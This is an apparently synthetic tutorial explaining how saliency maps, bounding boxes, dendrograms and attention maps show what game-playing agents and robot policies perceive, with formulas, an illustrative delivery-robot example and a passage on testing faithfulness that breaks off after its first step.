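# Saliency maps, bounding boxes and dendrograms for showing what an agent perceives

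## What an agent perceives and what a picture of it can show

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Many agents work from pictures. A game-playing program receives the screen, a self-driving car receives camera images, and some software assistants receive screenshots. These agents usually use a neural network to choose actions from pictures, and the network does too much arithmetic for a person to follow, so researchers draw displays of what the agent perceives. A saliency map is a heat map over the input that shows how strongly each region affects a chosen output. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object that a detector has found. A detector is a network that finds objects in an image and gives each a label, a position and a confidence. A dendrogram is a tree diagram that shows how a clustering procedure grouped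 items. Items join at a height equal to the distance at which the procedure merged them, so things a network represents in similar ways join low in the tree.

Our example is a delivery robot on a pavement. The robot is invented and all its numbers are illustrative. Its camera shows a pedestrian, a cyclist, a traffic cone and a shop sign, and it must choose between stop, slow and go. A saliency map, a set of bounding boxes and a dendrogram could each be captioned "what the robot sees", but they would show quite different things. Following one image from the camera to an action helps to tell them apart.

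### From image to action

The observation is the input the agent receives at one step, here an image or a short stack of images. A stack is often necessary because a single image does not show whether a cyclist is approaching or moving away. The state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation usually leaves out part of it, such as a child behind a parked van. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into action choices.

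*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy small enough to explain step by step. Its agents play Atari video games such as Pong. A program turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 80 by 80 pixels, which makes 6,400 numbers. Four convolutional layers then slide small filters over the picture, each halving its height and width, and the last layer outputs 800 numbers. A memory layer combines these with what it has kept from earlier frames and outputs 256 numbers. A list of numbers that a network uses internally to represent an input is called an embedding. Each layer produces its own, so the embedding of an image depends on which layer it comes from. A final layer turns the 256 numbers into one raw score per action, called a logit, plus one extra number.

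The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, then

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

With logits of 2.0 for stop, 1.0 for slow and 0.0 for go, the robot's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged, so a patch of image that raises the stop logit may not make stopping any more likely.

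The extra number is the estimated value of the state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines value as the cumulative reward an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. Rewards are the numerical feedback from which such an agent learns by trial and error. In symbols,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

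where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at the coming steps and $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. Greydanus and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 37 per cent as much.

Policy and value can depend on different parts of the same frame, so a description of what the agent is looking at is incomplete unless it names the output. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues found that the policy output became sensitive to a particular alien when the agent began to aim, while the value output still depended partly on an alien the agent had just destroyed. The value output became sensitive to the new target only as the shot and the reward approached. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) also computes separate saliency maps for the two outputs.

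Many current robots produce continuous movements instead of choosing from a short list of actions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines three models in which one network processes camera images together with a written instruction, and a second network, the action expert, converts the result into a sequence of movements. Drawing a saliency map for such a robot requires first reducing the movement to a single number. *STAR* (2026) does this by averaging the planned movements and scoring how strongly the average points in the direction the policy has chosen.

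### Four things "perceives" can mean

The claim that a delivery robot perceives a cyclist may mean only that the cyclist is in the input, so that the pixels reaching the network would differ if she were absent. Even this weak claim can fail, since shrinking a frame to 80 by 80 pixels can reduce a shop sign to a few grey dots. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows a phrase from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina", for the mistake of setting the standard too low. Someone with a powerful enough decoder might identify objects from the retina's signals, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Viewers don't need a saliency map, bounding box or dendrogram to check whether something is in the input. They can look at the plain frame, provided they see it at the size and quality at which it enters the network.

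A stronger claim is that the network encodes the cyclist, meaning that its embedding holds enough information to tell that she is there. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the embedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the linear version as $\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the embedding, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training the probe, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well, the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it.

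*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that encodes information its output does not depend on. The network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$ in three internal units, whose output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but replacing that 5 with any other number would leave the output at 9, because the last step multiplies it by zero.

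Dendrograms show what an agent perceives in the sense of what its network represents. They group inputs by the distances between their embeddings, so they can show that the robot's network represents cyclists as more like pedestrians than like cones. As with a probe, though, the grouping may reflect information that never affects which action the robot chooses.

"The robot perceives the cyclist" may also mean that a detector has found and labelled her. A bounding box shows this, but the policy that steers the robot may not use the detector's output. In some robots, the policy takes the detector's list of objects as its input, so it lacks information about any object the detector misses. In others, the detector runs separately on the same frame and the policy never receives its results, so the boxes on the monitor describe a different network from the one steering.

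Lastly, the claim may mean that the cyclist affects the action, so that altering her and nothing else changes the logits. Saliency maps are relevant to this sense because they measure how an output responds to changes in each region. *See like a Robot* (2026) reports a test on eight pick-and-place tasks, with a robot policy whose input includes a map of positions in space. Masking the target object and the robot itself lowered the success rate. Because any damage to an input may degrade a network's output, the test also included two control masks of the same size. The policy succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time with the mask moved to an irrelevant spot and 52.5 per cent with the same number of scattered pixels masked, both higher than with the object and robot hidden.

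A robot's policy can encode a fact without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the robot's instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the originally named object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Yet linear probes accurately recovered the new target from the policies' internal representations. The policies did not ignore language altogether, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success on the same group of tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. The encoded fact came from an instruction rather than from pixels, so the experiment does not show how often a policy encodes a visible cyclist and ignores her, but it does make it unsafe to assume that this never happens.

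Boxes and saliency maps can also highlight different parts of an image. *STAR* shows camera images with boxes around the task objects beside saliency maps for the predicted movement. In ordinary operation, the saliency was often weaker on the boxed object, or scattered over the robot's own body and the background. Our delivery robot might box the shop sign with 0.97 confidence even though blurring the sign changes no logit by more than 0.01. Glare on wet paving could also switch the robot from "go" to "slow" even though the detector has no label for glare and draws no box around it.

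Testing whether an agent acts on the information it encodes requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this by deleting features inside a model. The output flipped far more often when the deleted features were used by both a probe and the model's own computation than when the same number of features were used only by the probe. For robots, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* copies internal numbers from one run ("pick up the banana") into another ("pick up the apple") and measures how far the arm's path shifts. In one of the models, replacing what the action expert receives at a single layer out of 36 shifted the path more than half as far as changing the instruction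 would have.

### Five questions about perception

Viewers want different things from a display. Saulières reviews a framework by Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz for explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Dazeley and colleagues list five questions that an explanation of perception might address. Saliency maps, bounding boxes and dendrograms cover some of these questions better than others.

| Question | For the delivery robot | What the displays offer |
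| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent perceive? | What is on the pavement? | Boxes list what the detector found; a dendrogram shows which things the policy's network represents alike |
| How did that contribute to the action? | What in the frame bore on stopping? | A saliency map for the stop logit |
| Why not another action? | Why stop and not merely slow? | A saliency map for the gap between the stop and slow logits |
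| What change would alter the action? | What would have to differ for it to slow? | Nothing directly: someone must change the image or the scene and run the policy again |
| How did it affect the outcome? | Did stopping for the cyclist prevent a collision? | Very little: a map for the value shows only what the network's forecast depends on |

A saliency map can show why a robot stops without showing why it stops rather than slows. Suppose the robot's logits are 2.0 for stop, 1.0 for slow and 0.0 for a third action. Blurring the pedestrian lowers the stop and slow logits by 1.5 each, to 0.5 and −0.5, and the robot still favours stopping. Blurring the cyclist lowers only the stop logit, by 1.2 to 0.8, and the robot slows. The pedestrian is brightest on a map of the stop logit, although the cyclist determines whether the robot stops or slows. A map of the gap between the two logits would highlight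 the cyclist instead, because blurring the pedestrian leaves that gap unchanged.

Few methods produce the altered scene required by the fourth row of the table. Of 54 works on the importance of input features to an agent's choice, Saulières counts 32 that use saliency maps and five that produce a counterfactual state, a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Believable counterfactual states are hard to produce. In one example from the survey, a method had to generate a Ms Pac-Man screen on which the agent would move left instead of right, but Ms Pac-Man was missing from the screen it generated.

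### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Most of these techniques began with image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a photograph. A classifier can usually treat similar pictures alike, since two nearly identical photographs of a dog should both be labelled "dog". An agent often has to respond differently to similar pictures. Images of a pedestrian standing at the kerb and one just stepping off it differ by only a few pixels but require different actions. An agent can also pass the same street corner on the way to a customer and on the way back, and need to take a different turn each time.

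A robot that slows down will receive different images from one that does not, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) notes that an explanation may have to cover a series of related actions taken to avoid a later penalty, and that reinforcement learning agents generally learn without human-labelled examples linking observations to actions. A robot's decision to slow down therefore usually has no recorded correct answer to compare it with, unlike a classifier's label for a photograph of a dog.

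A saliency map of a single frame can be harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time. They were surprised to find that, as the ball approached, the agent's policy was sensitive to little besides its own paddle, and blurring the ball had hardly any effect. They attribute this to the ball and opponent moving in a fully predictable way, which left the agent little need to check them. But their method blurs only the current frame, and the memory layer still holds information from earlier ones. It is therefore safe to conclude that the ball in this frame barely affects this action, but not that the agent ignores the ball.

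*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2020) lists the failure to explain long-term causality among the drawbacks of saliency maps. It also separates explanations of perception from explanations of goals, plans and beliefs. If the delivery robot stops because a dispatcher has cancelled the order, no picture of the pavement will show why.

Most of the evidence comes from games, and a flat, brightly coloured screen with five moving objects is an easier test than a street. According to Saulières, most experiments with saliency maps for agents used Atari games. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 16 worked with video games, four with robotics and two with autonomous vehicles.

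### Who is looking

A developer uses these displays to find faults. If her robot stops at all the right moments, she may want to know whether it is responding to pedestrians or to a shop sign near where pedestrians happened to cross during training. After an accident, as Wells and Bednarz note, she would want to query the decisions that led up to it. She can run the policy a thousand times on altered frames, and she understands technical terms such as "logit".

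A bystander, or a passenger if the machine is a car, has only a second or two to read a display and no training in machine learning. Greydanus and colleagues consider plots of embeddings uninformative to people without that training, and a dendrogram built from embeddings probably has the same problem. Sado and colleagues cite research in which the explanations that users judged good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. A pedestrian in front of a delivery robot mostly wants to know whether it will stop for her. If its screen shows a box around her, she will probably assume that it will, but the box only shows that a detector found her.

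## Making a saliency map

To make a saliency map, a developer chooses an output to explain, a method for scoring each part of the image and a way of turning the scores into colours. Each choice can change which object looks brightest, so two correctly made maps of the same frame may disagree.

### Choosing the output

A developer who wants to know why the delivery robot stops can map the stop logit alone, all the logits together, or the value. A map of all the logits gives a high score to any region that affects any action, including regions that shift "slow" and "go" without making stopping less likely. A map of the value may show little about why the network prefers one action to another.

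Many game-playing agents output Q-values instead of logits. A Q-value is the cumulative reward the network expects if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that this number mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. They suggest also measuring the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state:

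$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The distinction matters in practice, because they found that a saliency method's performance differed considerably between the two kinds of value.

Mapping several outputs can also reveal faults that don't show in the agent's score. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) built an Atari agent that computed value and advantage in separate branches. When they mapped each branch separately, they found that only the advantage branch had learned anything, and they traced the problem to two programming errors in the value branch. The agent was still scoring over 3,000 points, about as well as a similar agent without the errors.

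For a robot that plans continuous movements $a_1,\dots,a_K$, *STAR* computes the single number $s$ that stands in for a logit:

$$\bar a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k,\qquad s=\bar a\cdot\frac{\bar a_0}{\lVert\bar a_0\rVert}$$

where $\bar a_0$ is the same average, held constant while the software takes derivatives. This has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The score responds only to changes along the direction the robot is already moving. If the delivery robot is driving straight ahead, a region that would make it drive faster gets a high score, and a region that would only make it swerve gets none.

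### Gradients and relevance

The cheapest methods use derivatives. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel gets brighter, and a gradient map shows its size:

$$G_a(i)=\left|\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, so researchers also call the saliency map a Jacobian map. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for all the pixels.

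A plain gradient map typically looks like a scatter of bright specks. In two Atari games, Rosynski and colleagues found so much noise among the important features that they judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this happens because changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce something that no longer looks like a real frame. A pixel can therefore score highly because of a change that would never occur in the game.

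Gradients can also miss what matters most. Suppose the robot's stop logit rises with the combined brightness of the pedestrian's pixels until it reaches 2.0, then stays there. If she is bright enough to be well past that point, making any of her pixels slightly brighter or darker changes nothing, so a gradient map leaves her dark. Yet removing her would bring the logit down to 0. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the derivative over $N$ steps between a baseline image $b$, such as a black frame, and the real image $x$:

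$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\left(b+\tfrac{n}{N}(x-b)\right)$$

The average of the gradients over the interpolated images includes the dimmer ones, where the logit is still rising, so the pedestrian gets a score. The method takes $N$ forward and backward passes, and any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies this method to agents that navigate by written instructions.

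Two other variants change the derivatives themselves. Guided backpropagation sets negative derivatives to zero as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM works with a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of numbers, $A^k$, with $Z$ cells, and Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average derivative:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\left(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\right)$$

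Software then stretches the result to the size of the frame, which produces soft blobs instead of specks. Rosynski and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable pictures. Grad-CAM worked better on poorly trained agents, but it sometimes produced inverted maps, and in the submarine game Seaquest it missed both the oxygen bar and the divers the agent had collected. Rosynski and colleagues also dispute an earlier finding that guided backpropagation mostly traces edges, whatever the network has learned. Clear pictures don't settle this dispute, because an edge detector would also produce them.

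Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form,

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the number held by unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ above, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received. If a stop logit of 2.0 is the sum of 3.0 from one unit and −1.0 from another, those units receive 3.0 and −1.0. The shares add up to the logit at every layer, provided that the network adds no constants of its own along the way.

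LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient map, but someone has to write a suitable rule for each type of layer. The map is fine-grained and signed, with evidence for the action in one colour and evidence against it in another. Under the basic rule, a completely black pixel gets no relevance because its $a_i$ is zero. This keeps a game's black background out of the map, but it can also leave out a pedestrian's black coat. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses LRP as its main saliency method for game-playing agents.

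### Blurring the frame and rerunning the policy

Making a perturbation map doesn't require derivatives. A researcher alters one region of the input, reruns the policy and records how much the output changes. The method uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent without adjustment, which Huber and colleagues consider its major advantage.

Greydanus and colleagues begin by making a blurred copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. The width of their blur is 3 pixels. They then blend the copy into the original around one location $(i,j)$:

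$$x'_u=(1-m_u)\,x_u+m_u\,\tilde x_u$$

For each pixel $u$, $x_u$ is the original brightness, $\tilde x_u$ is the brightness in the blurred copy, and $m_u$ is a mask value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the blurred copy to mix in. The mask is a smooth bump centred on the chosen location, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the mask is 1 at its centre, it falls to 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away, so the blur has no hard edge. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, which removes some of the information about its position.

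The next step is to run the policy again with the blurred frame in place of the current one. Earlier frames stay as they were. If $z$ is the list of logits from the original frame and $z'$ the list from the blurred one, the score for that location is half the squared change:

$$S_\pi(i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=\tfrac12\sum_a(z_a-z'_a)^2$$

The score for the value is $\tfrac12(V-V')^2$. Squaring removes the sign, so regions that support an action look the same as regions that count against it. It also exaggerates large effects, since doubling a change quadruples its score.

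A full map of an 80 by 80 frame would need 6,400 reruns. Greydanus and colleagues score only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the number to 256. They then enlarge the grid of scores to fit the game screen. The map typically shows a few smooth patches of colour over recognisable objects.

They used the maps to study agents that played well and agents that played badly. The maps led the researchers to revise their explanation of how their Pong agent won. They had thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. Besides the sensitivity to its own paddle already described, the maps showed that the policy became sensitive almost entirely to the ball after the winning shot. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent. The maps fit that explanation, but matches against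 a different opponent would test it more directly.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball scores repeatedly from behind. The far left of the wall became important to the value output quite suddenly and stayed so for about 70 frames, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected likely tunnel sites to matter from early in the game. In Space Invaders, the maps changed over the course of training. Half-trained agents were sensitive to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire without aiming, while fully trained agents were sensitive to particular targets.

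The maps also helped to find faults. Some partly trained Ms Pac-Man agents were sensitive to the corridors they had cleared of dots but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In the racing game Enduro, their agent was sensitive to distant mountains when it should have been avoiding another car. In a deliberate test, they added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's most probable action. Agents trained with these hints could not be told apart by their behaviour from agents trained with random pixels in the same place, but the two groups' saliency maps were clearly different.

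These frames are hand-picked, like many others in this field. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studies of game-playing agents typically map a few moments from a single agent and interpret the maps by eye. To avoid cherry-picking, Huber and colleagues used an algorithm to choose their example frame.

### Scoring one action

The Greydanus score can highlight a region that has no effect on the robot's choice. Suppose again that the logits for stop, slow and go are 2, 1 and 0. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Blurring the pedestrian changes the logits to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the score is

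$$\tfrac12\left(1.5^2+0^2+(-1.5)^2\right)=2.25$$

The robot now favours going, so a high score is reasonable. Blurring the shop sign changes the logits to 3, 2 and 1, which gives a score of $\tfrac12(1+1+1)=1.5$. This is two thirds of the pedestrian's score, even though the probability of each action hasn't changed.

Scoring the probabilities instead of the logits would solve this problem by giving the sign a score of zero. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. Even with probabilities, the map would not be specific to stopping. If blurring the cone swaps the logits for slow and go, the cone still gets a positive score, even though the probability of stopping is unchanged.

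*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which older saliency methods highlight two pieces that don't help to explain the program's move. The program, playing White, moves a bishop to trap two of Black's pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods highlight it because removing it worsens White's prospects whatever the program plays. They also highlight a black pawn because removing it makes a different move more attractive.

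Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), scores a region for one chosen action $\hat a$. It first applies the softmax function to the Q-values, which gives each action a share $P(s,a)$, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when the state $s$ becomes the altered state $s'$:

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

It then leaves out the chosen action and compares the remaining actions with one another:

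$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad D=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The final score combines the two measurements:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

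This is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either $\Delta p$ or $K$ is low. The formula makes sense only when $\Delta p$ is positive. If blurring a region makes the action more likely, that region needs separate treatment, such as a score of zero.

SARFA uses Q-values, but the same arithmetic works on the robot's logits. Blurring the pedestrian lowers the probability of stopping from 0.67 to 0.19, a fall of 0.48. Slow is one of the other two actions, and its share of their combined probability drops from 0.73 to 0.38, which gives $D=0.27$ and $K=0.79$. The score is 0.60. The table also includes the cone and the cyclist.

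| Region blurred | Logits for stop, slow, go | Half the squared change | Fall in probability of stopping | SARFA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Shop sign | 3, 2, 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic cone | 2, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The cyclist has the lowest Greydanus score, yet she is the only object besides the pedestrian whose blurring stops the robot from stopping.

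Whether $K$ belongs in the score is less clear. Without it, the pedestrian would get 0.65 instead of 0.60. Her score drops because blurring her makes going more attractive than slowing, which is a poor reason to consider her less relevant to stopping. Puri and colleagues report that the combined score matched human judgement better than either part alone on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. But Huber and colleagues object that such a comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.

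SARFA can also leave an important region dark when an agent strongly prefers one action. If the scores of two actions differ by 10, the preferred action has a probability of 0.99995. If blurring the pedestrian halves that gap to 5, the probability falls only to 0.993, so her saliency is less than 0.02. A map of the change in the gap would show her clearly.

### Blur, patch size and baseline

Every perturbation map depends on what replaces the original pixels. A slight blur removes a small ball but may leave a pedestrian who fills a third of the frame recognisable, so her saliency score is too low. A grey square hides her completely, but it adds edges and a colour that were not in the original image. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

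Black works well in most Atari games because, as Huber and colleagues note, it resembles the background, so covering an object with it effectively deletes the object. On a pavement, a black square might look like a hole, and if the robot slows down for it, the map will highlight an empty stretch of paving.

One precaution is to repeat the map with several replacements. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses the average image from a set of tasks as its main replacement, then checks the results with flat grey, a heavy blur and random noise. If the pedestrian is bright under all four, the result is unlikely to depend on any one of them.

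Patch size matters just as much. A patch smaller than the pedestrian's head leaves most of her visible, so the robot may stop for her anyway. A patch as wide as the pavement hides both her and the cyclist, so the map can't show which of them mattered. Even a well-chosen patch can mislead when either of two objects is enough to cause the same action. If the robot would stop for either of two pedestrians, blurring one leaves the other in view, so the robot still stops and both stay dark on the map unless they are hidden together.

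People often adjust these settings until the map looks reasonable, but Huber and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the map matches the agent's reasoning. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings across three methods. To choose among the combinations, they revealed pixels in order of saliency and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. They also excluded any combination that took more than three seconds per map. One of the methods, LIME, first divides the image into irregular segments, and its maps depended heavily on how the software drew those segments.

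### Attention maps and robot policies

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a policy adapted from a network that processes images and text together. These networks cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. They also contain attention layers, in which each token gathers information from others. Token $i$ gives patch $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

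where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers computed from the two tokens. The weights add up to 1. An attention map colours each patch by the weight it receives from the tokens that produce the movement. It needs no extra run, because the network has already computed the weights.

The typical picture is a coarse grid with some bright patches on an object and others scattered across the background. A patch with a large weight can still have little effect, because the layer multiplies each weight by another list of numbers, $v_j$, and adds up the results. If the shop sign has a weight of 0.8 but its $v_j$ is close to zero, it contributes almost nothing. Later layers may also discard what it does contribute.

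A network has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, called heads, so making a saliency map means choosing how to combine them. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) uses only the fifteenth layer and keeps the largest weight each patch receives from any movement token. It presents the result as a qualitative diagnostic, not as evidence of cause. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers, 16 movement tokens and the ten steps in which the policy refines its plan. It then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames and keeps only the positive values. In its examples, one policy's map emphasised the gripper and the object it held, while another's emphasised the place where the object had to go.

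Training can make attention maps sharper. *$A^3$-VLA* (2026) trains a policy to direct its attention to the object named in the instruction, and its maps concentrate on that object more consistently than those of two widely used policies, π0 and π0.5. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains with human gaze and also reports sharper maps than its baseline, whose maps are diffuse. Since the training rewarded this pattern of attention, the maps confirm that the training worked but are weaker evidence that the robot's movement depends on the highlighted object.

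*STAR* provides a case in which attention maps missed a change that two other measurements detected. It alters a policy while it runs, carrying information from earlier layers into later ones. To see whether the movement tokens became more sensitive to the task object, the researchers masked the object and measured the relative change in the tokens:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{masked}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

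At layer 18, this rose from 0.056 to 0.087. The object's share of the gradient map also rose on all five sets of test tasks. The attention maps looked much the same before and after. Masking the object had almost twice the effect of masking an equal area elsewhere.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use random masks to make perturbation maps for π0.5. Each mask blurs a random selection of patches at once. They run the policy on the masked images and record how far its planned movement $\hat a_k$ differs from the original $a^*$. A patch's score is based on the changes that occurred when it was hidden:

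$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(1-m_i^{(k)}\right)\lVert\hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

$N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the chance of keeping a patch, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if mask $k$ keeps patch $i$ and 0 if it hides it. Hiding many patches together helps with the problem of the two pedestrians, because some masks will cover both. But an irrelevant patch also gets a positive score, since other patches hidden at the same time may have changed the movement, so only the differences between scores are informative. The value of 0.3 for $p$ is given as the chance of keeping a patch in the algorithm but as a masking ratio in a table of results, so anyone repeating the method should check which is meant.

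Hiding each patch in turn would take 768 runs of the policy, because the robot has three cameras and each image has 16 by 16 patches. A map made with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as running the policy once, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for analysis after the event. They also warn that the method can fail when several movements are reasonable. If the delivery robot can pass a cone on the left or the right, a tiny change to the image might switch its route and produce a huge score.

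In a task where the robot closes a jar, the researchers' saliency maps from the wrist camera highlighted the gripper and the lid, while attention maps spread over the background. Across 41 tasks, they took the most salient tenth of the image and measured how much of it lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and reflections. The robot succeeded less often when that share was larger, with a correlation of −0.77. They tried five cut-offs and reported that this one gave the strongest correlation. The correlation does not show that reliance on the background caused the failures, because an unfamiliar task could make a robot both less successful and more sensitive to irrelevant details.

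All these maps concern one moment, although blurring a camera image may affect a task much later. Kim and Park address this by replacing an input during one phase of a task and letting the robot continue to the end. Their units are whole inputs, such as a camera view or the written instruction, not regions of an image. They add the inputs back in 128 random orders and average the gain in success from each:

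$$\hat\phi_b=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\ell=1}^{128}\left[V(B_\ell\cup\{b\})-V(B_\ell)\right]$$

Here $b$ is a unit, meaning one input during one phase, $B_\ell$ is the set of units already restored in order $\ell$, and $V$ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it fails. With 12 units, the calculation requires 1,664 runs of the whole task. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another, so a map from the start of a task may not show which inputs matter at the end.

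Robots that navigate by instructions raise a similar difficulty. A robot told to pass the café and then turn left may need an image from several seconds ago to know that it has already passed the café. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* that existing methods gave similar maps at different stages of an instruction. Their method estimates which part of the instruction each past image relates to and uses that estimate to refine the current map. They report better maps across several policies.

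### Colour and overlay

Software usually scales the scores so that the highest one gets the brightest colour. If it scales each frame separately, a pedestrian with the top score of 2.25 in one frame and a crack in the paving with the top score of 0.02 in the next would look equally important. Using one scale for the whole video avoids this. When Rosynski and colleagues compared the two methods, scaling each frame separately made the colours flash, while a shared scale gave smoother transitions and kept weak gradients looking weak.

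The colours also have to stand out from the scene. Greydanus and colleagues add policy scores to the image's blue channel and value scores to its red channel, but use green for the policy in games with blue backgrounds. Rosynski and colleagues lay the original frame over the map at 50 per cent opacity so that viewers can match the highlights to objects. If scores can be positive or negative, a scale with two colours and a neutral middle will distinguish evidence for an action from evidence against it.

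Some processing removes information. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* subtracts an average map, which helps show what is unusual about a frame. But if the robot's attention falls on the shop sign in every frame, the sign will disappear from the display. The paper also colours small differences between two policies grey, which makes the picture cleaner but hides weak effects. Enlarging a coarse grid adds false detail by creating smooth outlines that the measurements do not support. A highlight that ends at the cyclist's elbow may come from a score for a patch that also includes the wall behind her.

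A useful caption for the delivery robot's saliency map would therefore give the output, the change to the image and the brightness scale: "Fall in the probability of stopping when a 20-pixel patch is blurred; full brightness means a fall of 0.5."

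## Testing what a saliency map seems to say

Suppose the delivery robot stops and its saliency map is brightest over the cyclist. A developer will probably conclude that the robot stopped because it recognised a cyclist in its path. She could be wrong for two reasons. The map may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what the network computes. Or the map may be faithful, but the robot is responding to something else about that region, such as the yellow of the cyclist's jacket.

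Four steps take her from a bright region to a claim she can defend:

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If it looks much the same, it does not depend on what the network has learned.
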